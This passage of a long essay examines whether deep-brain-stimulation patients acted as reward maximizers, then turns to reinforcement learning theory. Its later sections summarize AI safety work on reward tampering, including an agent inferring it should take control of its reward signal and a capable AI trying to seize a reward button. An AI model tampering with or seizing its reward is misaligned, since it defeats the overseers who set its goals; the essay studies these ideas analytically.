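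Chronic pain gives a patient a continuing reason to use the stimulator, and her pain came back while she still had the device. As far as we know, however, most pain patients did not become compulsive. Tolerance may even discourage overuse in people who want only pain relief, because stimulation stops helping if they use it too often. Someone who also wants another sensation has more reason to turn up the current when the effect fades.

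Earlier dependence on drugs or alcohol is the most obvious difference between her and patients such as B-7, and there is some biological reason to think it matters. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, reversed the pain relief in five of Hosobuchi's six patients, so stimulation at some sites works partly through the body's own opioids. *Rewiring reward in addiction*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which surgeons stimulated the brains of heroin-dependent patients during operations, and the patients felt an intense euphoria like the one they got from heroin. Someone who has already felt and pursued that euphoria might respond to an electrode differently from someone who hasn't.

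However, the study did not compare them with people who had never taken heroin, so the patients' history may only have given them a name for what they felt. One woman's drinking is also not strong evidence that dependence made her compulsive. Many people who have brain surgery for pain have taken opioids for years. If a third of them had a history like hers, about a third of compulsive patients would have one even if it made no difference.

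## What patients felt, and when they declined more stimulation

When Portenoy and colleagues stimulated the thalamic patient in the clinic, she felt sexually aroused, but she also felt anxious, alternately hot and cold, and so thirsty that she drank a lot throughout the session. She had spent whole days at home stimulating herself into this state. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, treat her description as a sign that stimulation can be compelling without being pleasant.

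Two of the explanations for why patients stopped are that the current produced an urge without pleasure and that their values held them back. The best evidence on both is what the patients said, though their words can mislead. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, paying close attention to a pleasure can even make it fade.

### Measuring wanting and liking separately

Berridge judges how much an animal likes a taste by watching its face. Rats, monkeys and newborn babies lick their lips at something sweet and gape or shake their heads at something bitter. Researchers film the animal and count these reactions. They measure wanting by how fast the animal runs to food or how much it eats.

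Changing dopamine levels affects wanting much more than liking. Kringelbach and Berridge describe the main experiments in Scientific American. A colleague engineered mice with unusually high brain dopamine, and they ran faster than ordinary mice towards sweet rewards but licked their lips slightly less. Rats without dopamine starved unless someone nursed them, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar in their mouths.

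Electrodes can also separate wanting from enjoyment. Some currents make a rat eat large amounts of sweet food while it wipes its mouth and shakes its head, as if the food had turned bitter. Hypothalamic experiments in the 1960s showed that rats press a lever for currents that make them eat, so pressing doesn't reliably measure enjoyment.

The brain areas that increase liking are small. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, call them hedonic hotspots. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and the one in the nucleus accumbens takes up roughly a tenth of that structure. When researchers inject an opioid drug there, rats lick their lips, a sign of liking, at least twice as often at the taste of sugar. Injecting a drug that mimics dopamine there makes them eat more but does not make them like the sugar more. An opioid injected further back in the accumbens halves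 the liking reactions but still makes rats want food more.

If the human accumbens is similar, an electrode placed in it at random has about a one-in-ten chance of landing in the hotspot and a much better chance of landing somewhere that only increases wanting. This estimate applies only roughly, at best, to Heath's patients, because researchers mapped the hotspots with drugs, whereas a current excites any fibre near the electrode's tip. But direct stimulation in the right place can increase liking. Berridge's laboratory doubled rats' liking reactions by using light to activate cells in a hotspot of the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output.

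The accumbens can also produce fear. Injecting a drug that blocks one kind of excitatory signal into the front of the accumbens's inner shell makes rats eat more. Injecting it into the back makes them behave as if a predator were near, and injecting it in between can produce both effects within an hour. The boundary between these regions moves with the surroundings. More of the sites produced appetite in a rat's dark, quiet home room, and more produced fear under bright lights and loud rock music.

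B-7's mixed feelings about his septal button would be less puzzling if his electrode lay at a site that could produce both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The button may also have felt different at home than in Heath's laboratory. Both ideas are guesses, because they draw on the effects of a drug that blocks signals, which are a poor guide to the effects of a current that triggers them.

### Rereading the pleasure electrodes

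Heath wrote that stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth towards others, along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Berridge and Kringelbach note that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the current felt nice. In their reading, the stimulation made him want to press again and want sex, but it never brought him to orgasm or replaced sex.

They suggest that the current raised incentive salience, the pull that an object or action has when the brain marks it as worth pursuing. If the button gained that pull, B-19 would want to press it whether or not he enjoyed the result. If everything around him gained it, he might say that life suddenly seemed more attractive and worth pursuing, and a doctor who expected pleasure could easily record that as pleasure.

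According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath asked B-19 to describe the sensation, expecting words like "fantastic", but didn't get them. Heath wondered whether his patient was bad at expressing his feelings. This account comes from an interview with Berridge fifty years later, and it is hard to reconcile with the "almost overwhelming euphoria" in Moan and Heath's paper.

The lack of a delighted quotation from B-19 is a reason to doubt the textbook story, but far from a refutation of it. Heath wanted to show that the septal region was a site of pleasure, so he had good reason to print such a remark if B-19 made one. But doctors often summarize what patients say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the remark would be missing 50% of the time if the current had felt wonderful and 95% of the time if it had not. Someone who started out thinking both equally likely should then think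 it about 65% likely that the current did not feel wonderful.

People can work for something they don't feel. *Evolving Concepts* describes experiments in which cocaine addicts worked for infusions of cocaine, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low to produce any noticeable pleasure or arousal. This makes Berridge's reading of B-19 credible but doesn't show that it is right, because B-19 plainly noticed what his current did to him.

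### Evidence that some electrodes felt good

Heath never accepted that the stimulation produced only craving. In his interview with Hooper and Teresi, which HedWeb reproduces, he claimed that stimulating patients' "pleasure systems" stopped the rage attacks of violent psychotics and the pain of cancer and arthritis. Even if he was right, a person can stop raging or hurting without feeling pleasure.

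Heath also had evidence from recordings. *Brain Activity During Emotional States* (Heath, Cox and Lustick, 1974) describes a patient who could describe feelings clearly and had electrodes both deep in the brain and on its surface. Activity at certain sites correlated with pleasure or pain. This makes it harder to dismiss all of Heath's reports of pleasure as wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that stimulating the same sites would cause pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach argue that many brain regions respond to pleasure and only a few generate it, so an electrode could record activity linked to pleasure at a site where stimulation would produce no pleasure.

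B-7 said that his septal button made him feel "good", and the woman in Heath's 1969 film, who did not know when the current was on, told him he must be hitting a "goody place". Neither remark amounts to euphoria, but they are the patients' own words. Kringelbach and Berridge therefore go too far when they write in Scientific American that they have never come across evidence that a patient with one of these electrodes found it expressly pleasurable.

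Pleasure is also well documented at other sites. Kringelbach and Berridge describe an amputee whose brainstem electrode relieved the pain in his missing limb and also gave him deep feelings of pleasure. The British Psychological Society reports that a woman described a pleasant floating sensation and "a sweet shiver in my arms" when doctors stimulated her insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Stimulation elsewhere in her temporal lobe did not produce these sensations.

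*What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who smiled and felt euphoric when doctors stimulated the area around the nucleus accumbens. A smile is the closest human equivalent to a rat licking its lips. But this patient smiled on the side of the face opposite the electrode, so the current may have been driving the facial muscles directly. The reported euphoria is therefore better evidence of pleasure than the smile. A study by Gibson and colleagues, included in the review *How Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens Affects the Cingulate Gyrus*, found that some electrode contacts in this area made OCD patients mirthful during surgery and others did not. Only stimulation that caused mirth reduced activity in the front of the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain.

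Some electrodes therefore produce real pleasure, so whether stimulation caused pleasure or wanting has to be settled patient by patient. The thalamic patient and B-19 look more like cases of wanting, and B-7 seems to have had some of both. These differences don't determine whether the patients were reward maximizers, because the reward signal is defined in terms of its effect on behaviour. A person who pressed the button all day without enjoying it could still be maximizing that signal.

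### Why an urge without pleasure doesn't explain the pauses

If an electrode produces only wanting, each burst makes the next one more attractive, so the patient should press more. He should also have trouble getting enough, because stimulation that produces no pleasure may not produce satiety either. Normally, wanting dominates while an animal seeks food, and liking dominates while it eats, the stage that can lead to satiety. As people fill up on a food, it becomes less pleasant, and activity in a small part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, falls along with the pleasantness.

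The idea that stimulation produces wanting without liking explains why patients seldom described bliss, but by itself it predicts that they would keep pressing. They might pause because the urge fades soon after the current stops, as priming does in rats, or because they notice that pressing brings them nothing.

We can put both into a small model. Suppose the pull of the button *t* seconds after the last burst is

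*u* × 2^(−*t*/10) + *p*

where *u* is the urge that a burst creates, fading at the same rate as in the rat example, and *p* is the pleasure the patient expects from another burst. As before, he presses whenever the pull is greater than *a*, his best alternative. As invented values, let *u* be 3 and *a* be 1. Let *p* start at 2 and fall by a fifth with every press that turns out not to be enjoyable.

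At first he would press even without a recent burst, because *p* alone is greater than *a*. After ten presses without pleasure, *p* is about 0.2, but if he presses every five seconds, the urge never falls below 2.1, and he keeps going. Noticing that the button isn't enjoyable doesn't stop him while he is pressing, but it matters when someone interrupts him. After a 20-second break, the urge is just under 1, and he doesn't go back. With his original expectations, he would have resumed immediately.

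With both assumptions, an urge without pleasure can therefore produce a bout that ends. But the patient would then lose interest for good, whereas B-7 went on using his septal button for seventeen weeks. Most likely he kept coming back for relief from drowsiness or because he remembered feeling good, and neither of these is an urge without pleasure.

The assumption that the urge fades quickly also does not fit well with Berridge's account of addiction. He argues that objects and places associated with a drug can revive the craving long after the last dose because the dopamine system has become more sensitive, a change that can last half a lifetime in rats. A stimulator on a patient's belt is a similar object, and he sees it all day. If the current made the button itself attractive, a portable unit should have been harder to leave alone than a lever in a laboratory. The thalamic patient, who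 demanded her stimulator back after each break, fits that prediction, but B-7 fits it only partly.

If a patient still felt an urge to press the button but stopped because it gave him no pleasure, he would be judging the signal by something other than its strength. That would count against his being a reward maximizer, although he might still be a pleasure maximizer. No well-documented patient clearly stopped for this reason. B-10 is the most likely to have done so, since his thalamic button irritated him, but he reportedly pressed it at a high rate.

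### Mood and voltage in modern patients

Since the 1990s, surgeons have put electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens to treat depression and OCD. Patients usually can't change the voltage themselves, but doctors often ask how they feel at each setting, and patients can ask for more.

Stimulation can change mood abruptly. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose doctors filmed him at several settings. He rated his mood at 51 to start, on a scale where higher scores are worse. Raising the stimulation on the right side of his brain to 3.5 volts lowered his score only to 43. When the doctors added 2.5 volts on the left, he became ecstatic, paced around the room, grabbed an examiner by the leg and moved his arms as if conducting an orchestra. His score dropped to −4. Back at his usual settings, he was fairly calm again and scored 46. During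 the ecstasy he rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, so his ratings seem not to have fully reflected his state.

*Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became overexcited and hypersexual with his electrodes on, and more so at 3 volts or above. Both effects went away at 1 volt. *A case of mania following deep brain stimulation for obsessive compulsive disorder* reports a full manic episode in a young woman with electrodes near the accumbens. These patients may have felt wonderful, but their doctors regarded the state as a side effect and, in the first case, lowered the voltage to stop it.

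Most patients with accumbens electrodes have had no such experience. The review *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression* describes a patient whose obsessions did not improve, and whose depression improved very little, after a month at 2 volts in the accumbens. It also describes how Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues varied the voltage from 0 to 5 in one-volt steps in three depressed patients, without the patients or the assessors knowing the setting. The patients' scores improved with the current on and got worse with it off, according to *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*, a 2025 review.

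That was an improvement in depression, which is different from an increase in pleasure. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports that the three patients did not improve significantly on the questions closest to pleasure, such as the inability to feel. With only three people, the study could have detected only a very large change. In a later group of eleven, depression scores had halved in 45% of patients after a year. The 2025 review puts full remission at 9%, which would be one person in eleven.

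Stimulation can help even a patient who doesn't feel it. Discover's *More on Deep Brain Stimulation for OCD* describes someone who had responded very well and then suddenly relapsed after about a year. The battery had run out, and nobody knew until the symptoms returned. If the current had been producing an enjoyable sensation, the patient would presumably have noticed when it stopped. A patient with a button to control such an electrode would have had no reason to press it except to treat the illness.

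Researchers disagree about whether the reward system is a safe target. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that doctors who stimulate it will end up with patients who demand more and more current. She stimulates a different region, area 25. Her first patient felt a sudden calm at 6 volts, compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring, and lost the feeling as soon as the current went off. Mayberg says the lasting benefit comes gradually and has nothing to do with euphoria. One of her patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that this would not happen.

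Schlaepfer stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, the pathway along the hypothalamus where stimulation makes rats press fastest. He told Nautilus that he had never seen even mild mania in these patients, and that the worst effect of too much current was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. If he is right, stimulation there may not excite people much. But a steady current that doctors adjust may be less compelling than a burst with every press. Mayberg was making a prediction, and the best evidence for it is a patient with electrodes in the accumbens, whose case Schlaepfer helped to publish.

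### The man who asked to be a little happier

Schlaepfer, Synofzik and Joseph Fins published the case in 2012, under the title "How Happy Is Too Happy?". The patient was the man in Tübingen on whom Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. He was 33 and had severe OCD and generalized anxiety. His electrodes had worked well for some years, and he had come in for a new battery. Nautilus gives his ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10:

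| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety | The patient's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 | Little change |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | Slightly better |
| 3 volts | About normal | About normal | He and Synofzik settled on this |
| 4 volts | 10 | None | A huge smile; "like being high on drugs" |
| 5 volts | No score | 7 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" |

This is the clearest account of pleasure produced by electrical stimulation near the site Heath favoured. The patient's rating of his well-being rose from 3 to 10 over a two-volt increase, so a doctor who stopped at 2 volts would have concluded that the electrode had little effect. If the patient knew whether the voltage was rising or falling, expectation may have raised some of his ratings, but it would hardly explain why his anxiety vanished at 4 volts and returned at 5.

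We can learn little about his values from his dislike of 5 volts, because someone who wanted only to feel as good as possible would also have turned it down. If he had cared only about the difference between the two scores, he would still have preferred 4 volts, where the difference was 10, to 5 volts, where it would have been 3 even if his well-being had stayed at 10.

The choice of 3 volts over 4 is more interesting, because he had just felt the better setting and agreed to do without it. But he made that choice with Synofzik, whose reasons included sparing an expensive battery. The next day, before going home, the man asked Synofzik to turn the current up after all. He said he felt fine but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

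The patient accepted the lower setting at first and asked for more a day later. This timing is hard to explain with a short-lived craving created by the strong current. Such a craving should have been strongest when Synofzik lowered the voltage, and much weaker after a night at 3 volts. He was probably acting on his memory of how good 4 volts had felt, which suggests an ordinary desire for a known pleasure rather than wanting without liking.

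He also asked only to be a little happier for a few weeks, whereas a reward maximizer who knew that 4 volts gave a perfect score should have asked for 4 volts permanently. Perhaps he had in mind a level of happiness that suited his life. Or he may have thought that a doctor was more likely to agree to a small request, and a maximizer would bargain that way too.

Synofzik refused, telling the man that constant rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall so that they can feel good events as good. The patient gave in and went home at 3 volts. In their paper, Synofzik and his colleagues argued that doctors need not go beyond an established therapeutic level because a patient asks, just as patients do not decide how to set a pacemaker. They did not think it was necessarily unethical to raise someone's happiness with a current, but they thought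 there was too little evidence that it would do the patient good.

We don't know whether the patient was persuaded or just had no way to change the setting. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups. Lone Frank, who tells the story in Nautilus, wonders whether he found a more obliging doctor. He may equally have felt well and seen no need to return, though he would have needed someone to replace the battery within about five years.

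A second patient wanted to keep a pleasant setting. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, recounts a case from the Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys, who was treating a young woman with OCD. At one setting her compulsions were no better, but she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to leave it there because she finally felt well. Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

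She had gone into surgery to get rid of her compulsions, and was now willing to keep them in exchange for the feeling. This looks like a reward signal displacing the goal it was supposed to serve, but she may have wanted relief from OCD because she expected it to make her happy, and the current did that directly. Schermer doubts that such a patient is better off, since feeling good and living well are different things, and also questions whether a request made under the influence of the current is the patient's own. Denys could have tested this by asking the woman again with the current off.

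### Strong values or a weak pull

Synofzik, Denys and Schermer give several reasons for turning down a pleasant current: a life should have ups and downs, treatment should relieve suffering, and well-being is more than a good mood. Patients could share these values, which would give them a reason not to press a working button. But in Synofzik's and Denys's cases, the patients wanted the current, and the objections came from their doctors.

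A case shows that a patient's own values held him back only if he felt a strong urge for more stimulation, was free to take it, and declined for a reason other than how the current felt. If he declined because of how it felt, he may have just chosen the setting that felt best.

| Patient | Sign of a strong pull | Free to take more? | What the patient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synofzik's patient | Perfect score at 4 volts, and a request the next day | No | Gave in to a refusal |
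| Denys's patient | Asked to keep a setting that didn't treat her OCD | No | Lost the setting when Denys switched it off |
| Two interviewed OCD patients who found their high "a bit too much" | Weak, because part of the experience was unpleasant | No | Were content for it to end |
| B-7 | Highest count at his septal button | Yes, up to the unit's limit | Paused often, for reasons nobody recorded |
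| The thalamic patient | Tampered with the device and injured her finger | Yes, until her family stepped in | Sometimes begged for limits |

The thalamic patient comes closest to declining stimulation for the sake of something else she cared about, if that is why she begged for limits, but she could not act on it for long. B-7 stopped while he was free to keep pressing his favourite button, and he would be the ideal case if anyone had asked him why.

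People restrained by their values may still be more common than this table suggests. A patient who loves the stimulation but uses it for ten minutes a day because he wants to get on with his work will have a low button count and no complaints. His medical records will look the same as those of a patient whose electrode does very little.

A doctor could test whether a patient held back because of his values or because the stimulation had little pull by measuring the pull first. The patient would rate a range of settings blind, as Schlaepfer's patients did, and then work for access to the best one until he no longer found it worth the effort. Then he would take home a control that reached the same setting. If he used it much less than the test predicted, and could say what he was limiting his use for, his values would be the natural explanation. If the best setting barely changed his ratings,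 he would have had nothing to resist. Most of the accumbens patients treated for depression would probably fall into this second group. Synofzik's patient would have been a good candidate for the first if anyone had given him the control.

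## Reinforcement learning theory: reward as a teaching signal and as a goal

The man in Tübingen tried 4 volts once, and the next day he asked for more current. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from a numerical reward, suggests two accounts of a request like his. The current may have strengthened whatever he was thinking and doing when it arrived, or he may have remembered the feeling, predicted that more current would bring it back, and sought it. The difference matters because a signal can strengthen a person's behaviour even if he has no interest in it, but he is a reward maximizer only if he seeks the signal for its own sake.

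### Learning what a button pays

The simplest learner keeps one number, *Q*, for each thing it can do, as an estimate of what that action pays. After each try it receives a reward *r* and moves *Q* part of the way towards it:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

The arrow means "becomes", and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference *r* − *Q*, called the prediction error, is positive when the reward is better than expected and zero when it is exactly as expected, at which point learning stops. Most midbrain dopamine neurons behave much like this error. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, they fire more for a tenth or two of a second when a reward is better than predicted, keep firing at the same rate when it matches the prediction, and briefly fire less when it is worse.

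Suppose a button gives a reward of 10, the learner's other activities already have a *Q* of 5, *α* is 0.1 and the button's *Q* starts at 0. The first press raises the button's *Q* to 1 and the second to 1.9. After *n* presses it is 10 × (1 − 0.9^*n*), which is about 4.7 after six presses and 5.2 after seven. The button's *Q* therefore stays below that of the other activities until the seventh press, and a learner that always chose the activity with the highest *Q* would never start pressing. Something has to lead it to press, such as a programmer who makes it act at random now and then, or a doctor who puts the button in a patient's hand. If it acts at random one time in ten, and half of those random acts are presses, it will need about 140 choices to make seven presses.

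This learner is model-free, meaning it repeats actions that brought reward before, without predicting what will happen. A model-based learner represents which actions lead to which outcomes and uses this to choose. It presses the button as soon as it learns that pressing gives a reward of 10, and stops as soon as it learns that the button is unplugged. A model-free learner with a *Q* of 10 would make seven unrewarded presses after the button was unplugged before *Q* fell below 5.

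### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that people misunderstand what *r* does in rules like this one. The term *r* appears only in the update, where it changes the learner, and nothing in the rule makes the learner think about *r* or want it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, which is close to what a reward maximizer would do. He argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

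His main example is a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the earlier thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely next time. If the person was thinking about his friends and the nearby pizza shop, those thoughts get stronger. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if he was having them. Someone who often thinks "this will activate my reward circuitry" would gradually come to care about reward itself, but most people don't think about that when they go for pizza.

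Turner then imagines an AI that people have trained to put trash away by pressing a reward button. The AI learns what the button does. If it pressed the button, it would strengthen its own tendency to press, but it has no existing desire for that. It would also become a system that no longer puts trash away, so caring about putting trash away gives it a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. They have learned to care about things such as dogs, so they don't want to become the person wireheading would make them.

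One objection is that many reinforcement learners provably end up with the best possible behaviour for their reward. Turner answers that the proofs assume a learner that tries everything often enough. If people met that condition, they would eventually travel to the other side of the world for a pleasurable drug. In the button example, a learner that never makes its first seven presses doesn't meet the condition either, so it never learns to keep pressing.

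Turner limits his argument in ways that matter for the patients. He is writing mainly about model-free methods, and he accepts that some planners, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, would pursue reward because their designers define them that way. He also accepts that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people, if offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. He agrees that if a learner happens to press the button early on, credit assignment will make it press again. He advises keeping the button away from the learner until it can foresee the effects, as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

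In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. An adult patient is in a similar position, because he knows that the button is supposed to do something to his brain and may think of it as a pleasure button before he presses it.

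### Agents that plan for reward

A planner that predicts its own reward can pursue that reward even if it has never pressed a button. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that must learn its goal from observation. If people send the agent a large reward when they like the state of the world, it may infer that its goal is to bring about that state. It may also infer that its goal is to have the reward sent, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has a reason to take control of the signal.

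A numerical example shows why the agent might act on a suspicion. Suppose it receives a reward of 5 a turn for doing its task and has 100 turns left. It suspects that sending itself the signal would count as success and bring 10 a turn. If it is wrong, it loses 5 by trying this once. If it is right, it gains an extra 5 on each of the 100 turns, or 500 in total. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks its suspicion has more than about a 1% chance of being true. With only one turn left, it would need to think the suspicion more likely than not. Cohen and colleagues discuss making agents short-sighted as one remedy, although they have concerns about all the remedies they cover.

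A patient with a stimulator has already run this trial. The button delivers the signal without the food or company that normally comes with it, and the patient can find out how much he likes that. Denys's patient, who was willing to keep her compulsions once a stimulator setting made her happy, behaved somewhat like Cohen's agent after a successful trial. But the agent learns about its goal only from its observations and has nothing else to check the signal against. A patient knows that a surgeon put a wire in her head, and she can decide that the feeling is no evidence of whether her life is going well.

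A planner can also be designed to have no incentive to change its reward. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a principle they call current-RF optimization. The agent uses its present reward function (RF), the rule that scores outcomes, to judge every plan, including plans that would change that function. Suppose a factory robot scores a point for each part it assembles. A plan to rewrite the rule so that it scores a million points for doing nothing is worthless by the present rule, because it produces no assembled parts. In Turner's similar explanation, people don't wirehead because they judge a life at the button by what they care about now.

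Model-free training can also produce something that behaves like a planner. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the levers sometimes swap. A network with no memory learns to pull the rewarded lever and keeps pulling it after a swap, until more training slowly reverses the habit. If the network also receives its recent choices and rewards as input, the same training over many swaps can teach it to change levers after a few failures, with no further training. It now tracks which lever is rewarded and chooses it. So a person may not act in a model-free way, even if the brain's teaching signal is entirely model-free.

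### Byrnes and the reward button

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who bases his work on neuroscience, gives a different account. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarizes his view that one part of the brain learns from experience, while another, mostly hardwired, sets the goals and reward signals that guide the learning. In Byrnes's account, the learning part builds a value function, an estimate of how good a situation or plan is. The brain chooses plans that this function rates highly, and reward corrects the ratings afterwards. A person therefore pursues whatever he has learned to rate highly, which may or may not include the reward.

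In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) asks what would happen if programmers connected the reward of a brain-like AI to a physical button. He thinks the AI would want people to press it. A press is an obvious event just before the reward, so credit assignment would easily link the two. A few presses would be enough, just as one delicious meal can make people plan a return to the restaurant. Only telling the AI about the button would not work, in the same way that people get hooked on addictive drugs by trying them, not by hearing about them. He considers the scheme a terrible plan because a capable AI would try to seize the button.

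The scheme depends on the button being the strongest source of reward. Byrnes warns that other drives, such as curiosity, could "outvote" it, and suggests that the programmers weaken or turn off those drives. A reader objected that people addicted to drugs often wish they could stop wanting them. Byrnes replied that this wish comes from people's other innate drives, which compete with the drug. He compared an AI without competing drives to a person with clinical depression, for whom music, friends and curiosity have lost their appeal.

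Heath's patients had a reward button but kept their other drives, so Byrnes's account predicts that the button would become one desire among several, and hardest to resist for someone whose other desires had faded. This fits Heath's remarks about mood and the case of B-19, who was depressed and protested when the staff took his button away. It is also consistent with the man in Tübingen asking for more after a single experience of 4 volts, whereas the simple learner above, with its *α* of 0.1, would have needed several.

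But the account can fit almost any patient, because we can say that his other drives were weak if he presses a lot and strong if he presses little. The explanation would be much better if researchers had measured how much each patient cared about food, company and money before giving them the button, then used those measurements to predict who would press the most.

### Why a reward maximizer might pause

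Suppose that the reward of 10 from the button described earlier falls by 2 with each press and recovers completely overnight. A planner that only maximizes reward presses three times, for 10, 8 and 6, then stops because a fourth press would give 4 and its other activities give 5. The next morning it presses three more times. An observer would see a short bout, a free choice to stop while the button still worked, an interest in other activities and a return the next day. Pressing in bouts therefore does not show that a subject is not a reward maximizer.

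A maximizer could look even more restrained if the payoff recovered gradually. Suppose it rises by 2, up to a maximum of 10, for each turn the agent spends on something else. If the agent presses three times and then takes three turns off, it earns 24 from the button and 15 from other activities, or 6.5 a turn. If it alternates one press with one turn off, it earns 7.5 a turn. A far-sighted maximizer would therefore alternate, and it would look like a patient taking regular doses of medicine. It would stop pressing even when the next press was worth 8 and the alternative 5, because waiting makes later presses more rewarding. So even a patient who stops while the current is still more rewarding than anything else might be maximizing reward by waiting.

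The simple model-free learner handles a fading payoff badly. Suppose its *Q* for the button has risen to 10, its other activities are worth 5, and the payoff starts at 10 and drops by 2 with each press until it reaches zero. The learner presses ten times before *Q* falls below 5, and the last seven presses pay less than 5. The next morning the button pays 10 again, but *Q* is still about 4.8, so the learner leaves it alone. To come back every day, it would need separate estimates for a rested button and one it had just pressed. B-7 returned to his septal button for seventeen weeks. If its effect faded and recovered, his brain must have kept track of those changes in some way.

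### Redish's model of addiction

These examples explain why people might stop, but they do not explain the woman with the thalamic electrode. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the University of Minnesota neuroscientist David Redish proposed a mechanism that could explain cases like hers, although he was writing about cocaine. In ordinary learning, the prediction error falls to zero as *Q* approaches *r*, so *Q* stops growing. Redish noted that cocaine raises dopamine directly through its chemistry. If dopamine carries the prediction error, the drug produces a positive error even when the user fully expected its effect.

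His equations also deal with delays and chains of actions. For a single action with no delay, they reduce to

*Q* ← *Q* + *α* × max(*r* − *Q* + *D*, *D*)

where *D* is the extra dopamine from the drug and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. Without the max, *Q* would settle at *r* + *D*. With it, the error can never fall below *D*, so *Q* grows by at least *αD* with every dose and never levels off.

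The extra signal can be small. In one of his simulations, Redish made *D* one-fortieth of the drug's ordinary reward. If our button gives a reward of 10, the same ratio makes *D* 0.25. *Q* passes 10 after 36 presses and then rises by 0.025 with each press. After 1,200 presses, the number B-19 made in one session, *Q* is about 39. With a normal reward of the same size, *Q* would be just under 10 and would never exceed it.

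Redish's learner chooses options in proportion to their values instead of always taking the best one. When an alternative is worth 5, it picks the button about 67% of the time at a *Q* of 10 and 89% of the time at a *Q* of 39, so it still takes breaks, but less often. It would choose an alternative worth 20 most of the time early on, but only about a third of the time later. Redish used the same rule to explain why people choose cocaine less often when researchers offer them more money instead. He also predicted that such offers work best early, before the drug's value has grown too large.

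According to this model, a compulsive user is not a reward maximizer. A learner with a *Q* of 39 usually presses the button for a reward of 10 when it could have had 20 elsewhere, so it gets less than it would with an accurate estimate. Counting *D* as part of the reward would raise the button's total only to 10.25. If the thalamic patient's brain worked like this, she stimulated herself all day because her learning system had badly overestimated the value of the current. Her requests for limits are then easier to understand, because she could have recognized, independently of that system, that the button was not worth what she lost by pressing it.

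Redish thought it very unlikely that values really grow without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated drug use. He got similar results when he let dopamine's effect shrink by 1% with each dose, which kept all the values finite. Redish, Jensen and Johnson later treated addiction more broadly in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), as a malfunction of decision-making that can happen in several ways.

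### Experiments on Redish's model

The model's most distinctive prediction is that blocking should not occur with cocaine. In blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. If the tone and a light are then presented together before the food, the animal learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. With cocaine there should always be an error, so the animal should learn about the light as well.

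Most experiments have gone against this prediction. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested it with cocaine, and Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, cite evidence that blocking still occurs with addictive drugs. The experiment that came closest to supporting the prediction used nicotine. *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* reports that, in a study of 134 rats, blocking was absent in the animals that responded most strongly for the drug. If that result holds, the mechanism may operate in some individuals and not others, which would be consistent with one pain patient becoming compulsive when most did not.

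In Redish's model, a smaller dose than usual also should not lower the drug's learned value, because the error never drops below *D*. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* and found instead that rats pressed less when the dose was smaller than they expected. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises Redish's model so that it no longer conflicts with blocking. It adds a reward threshold that rises with long drug use, so an ordinary meal or conversation also seems less rewarding to a heavy user than before.

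Lehmann and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by recording from dopamine neurons in rats. One tone came before sugar water, another before the opioid remifentanil and a third before nothing. If the drug's value had grown out of control, the neurons should have responded more strongly to the drug's tone than to the sugar's. The responses of 21 neurons to the two tones did not differ significantly, even though the rats worked harder for the drug. Rats that had received the drug responded more strongly to the sugar tone than rats that had not. These results look more like a general increase in sensitivity to signals than runaway learning about one reward.

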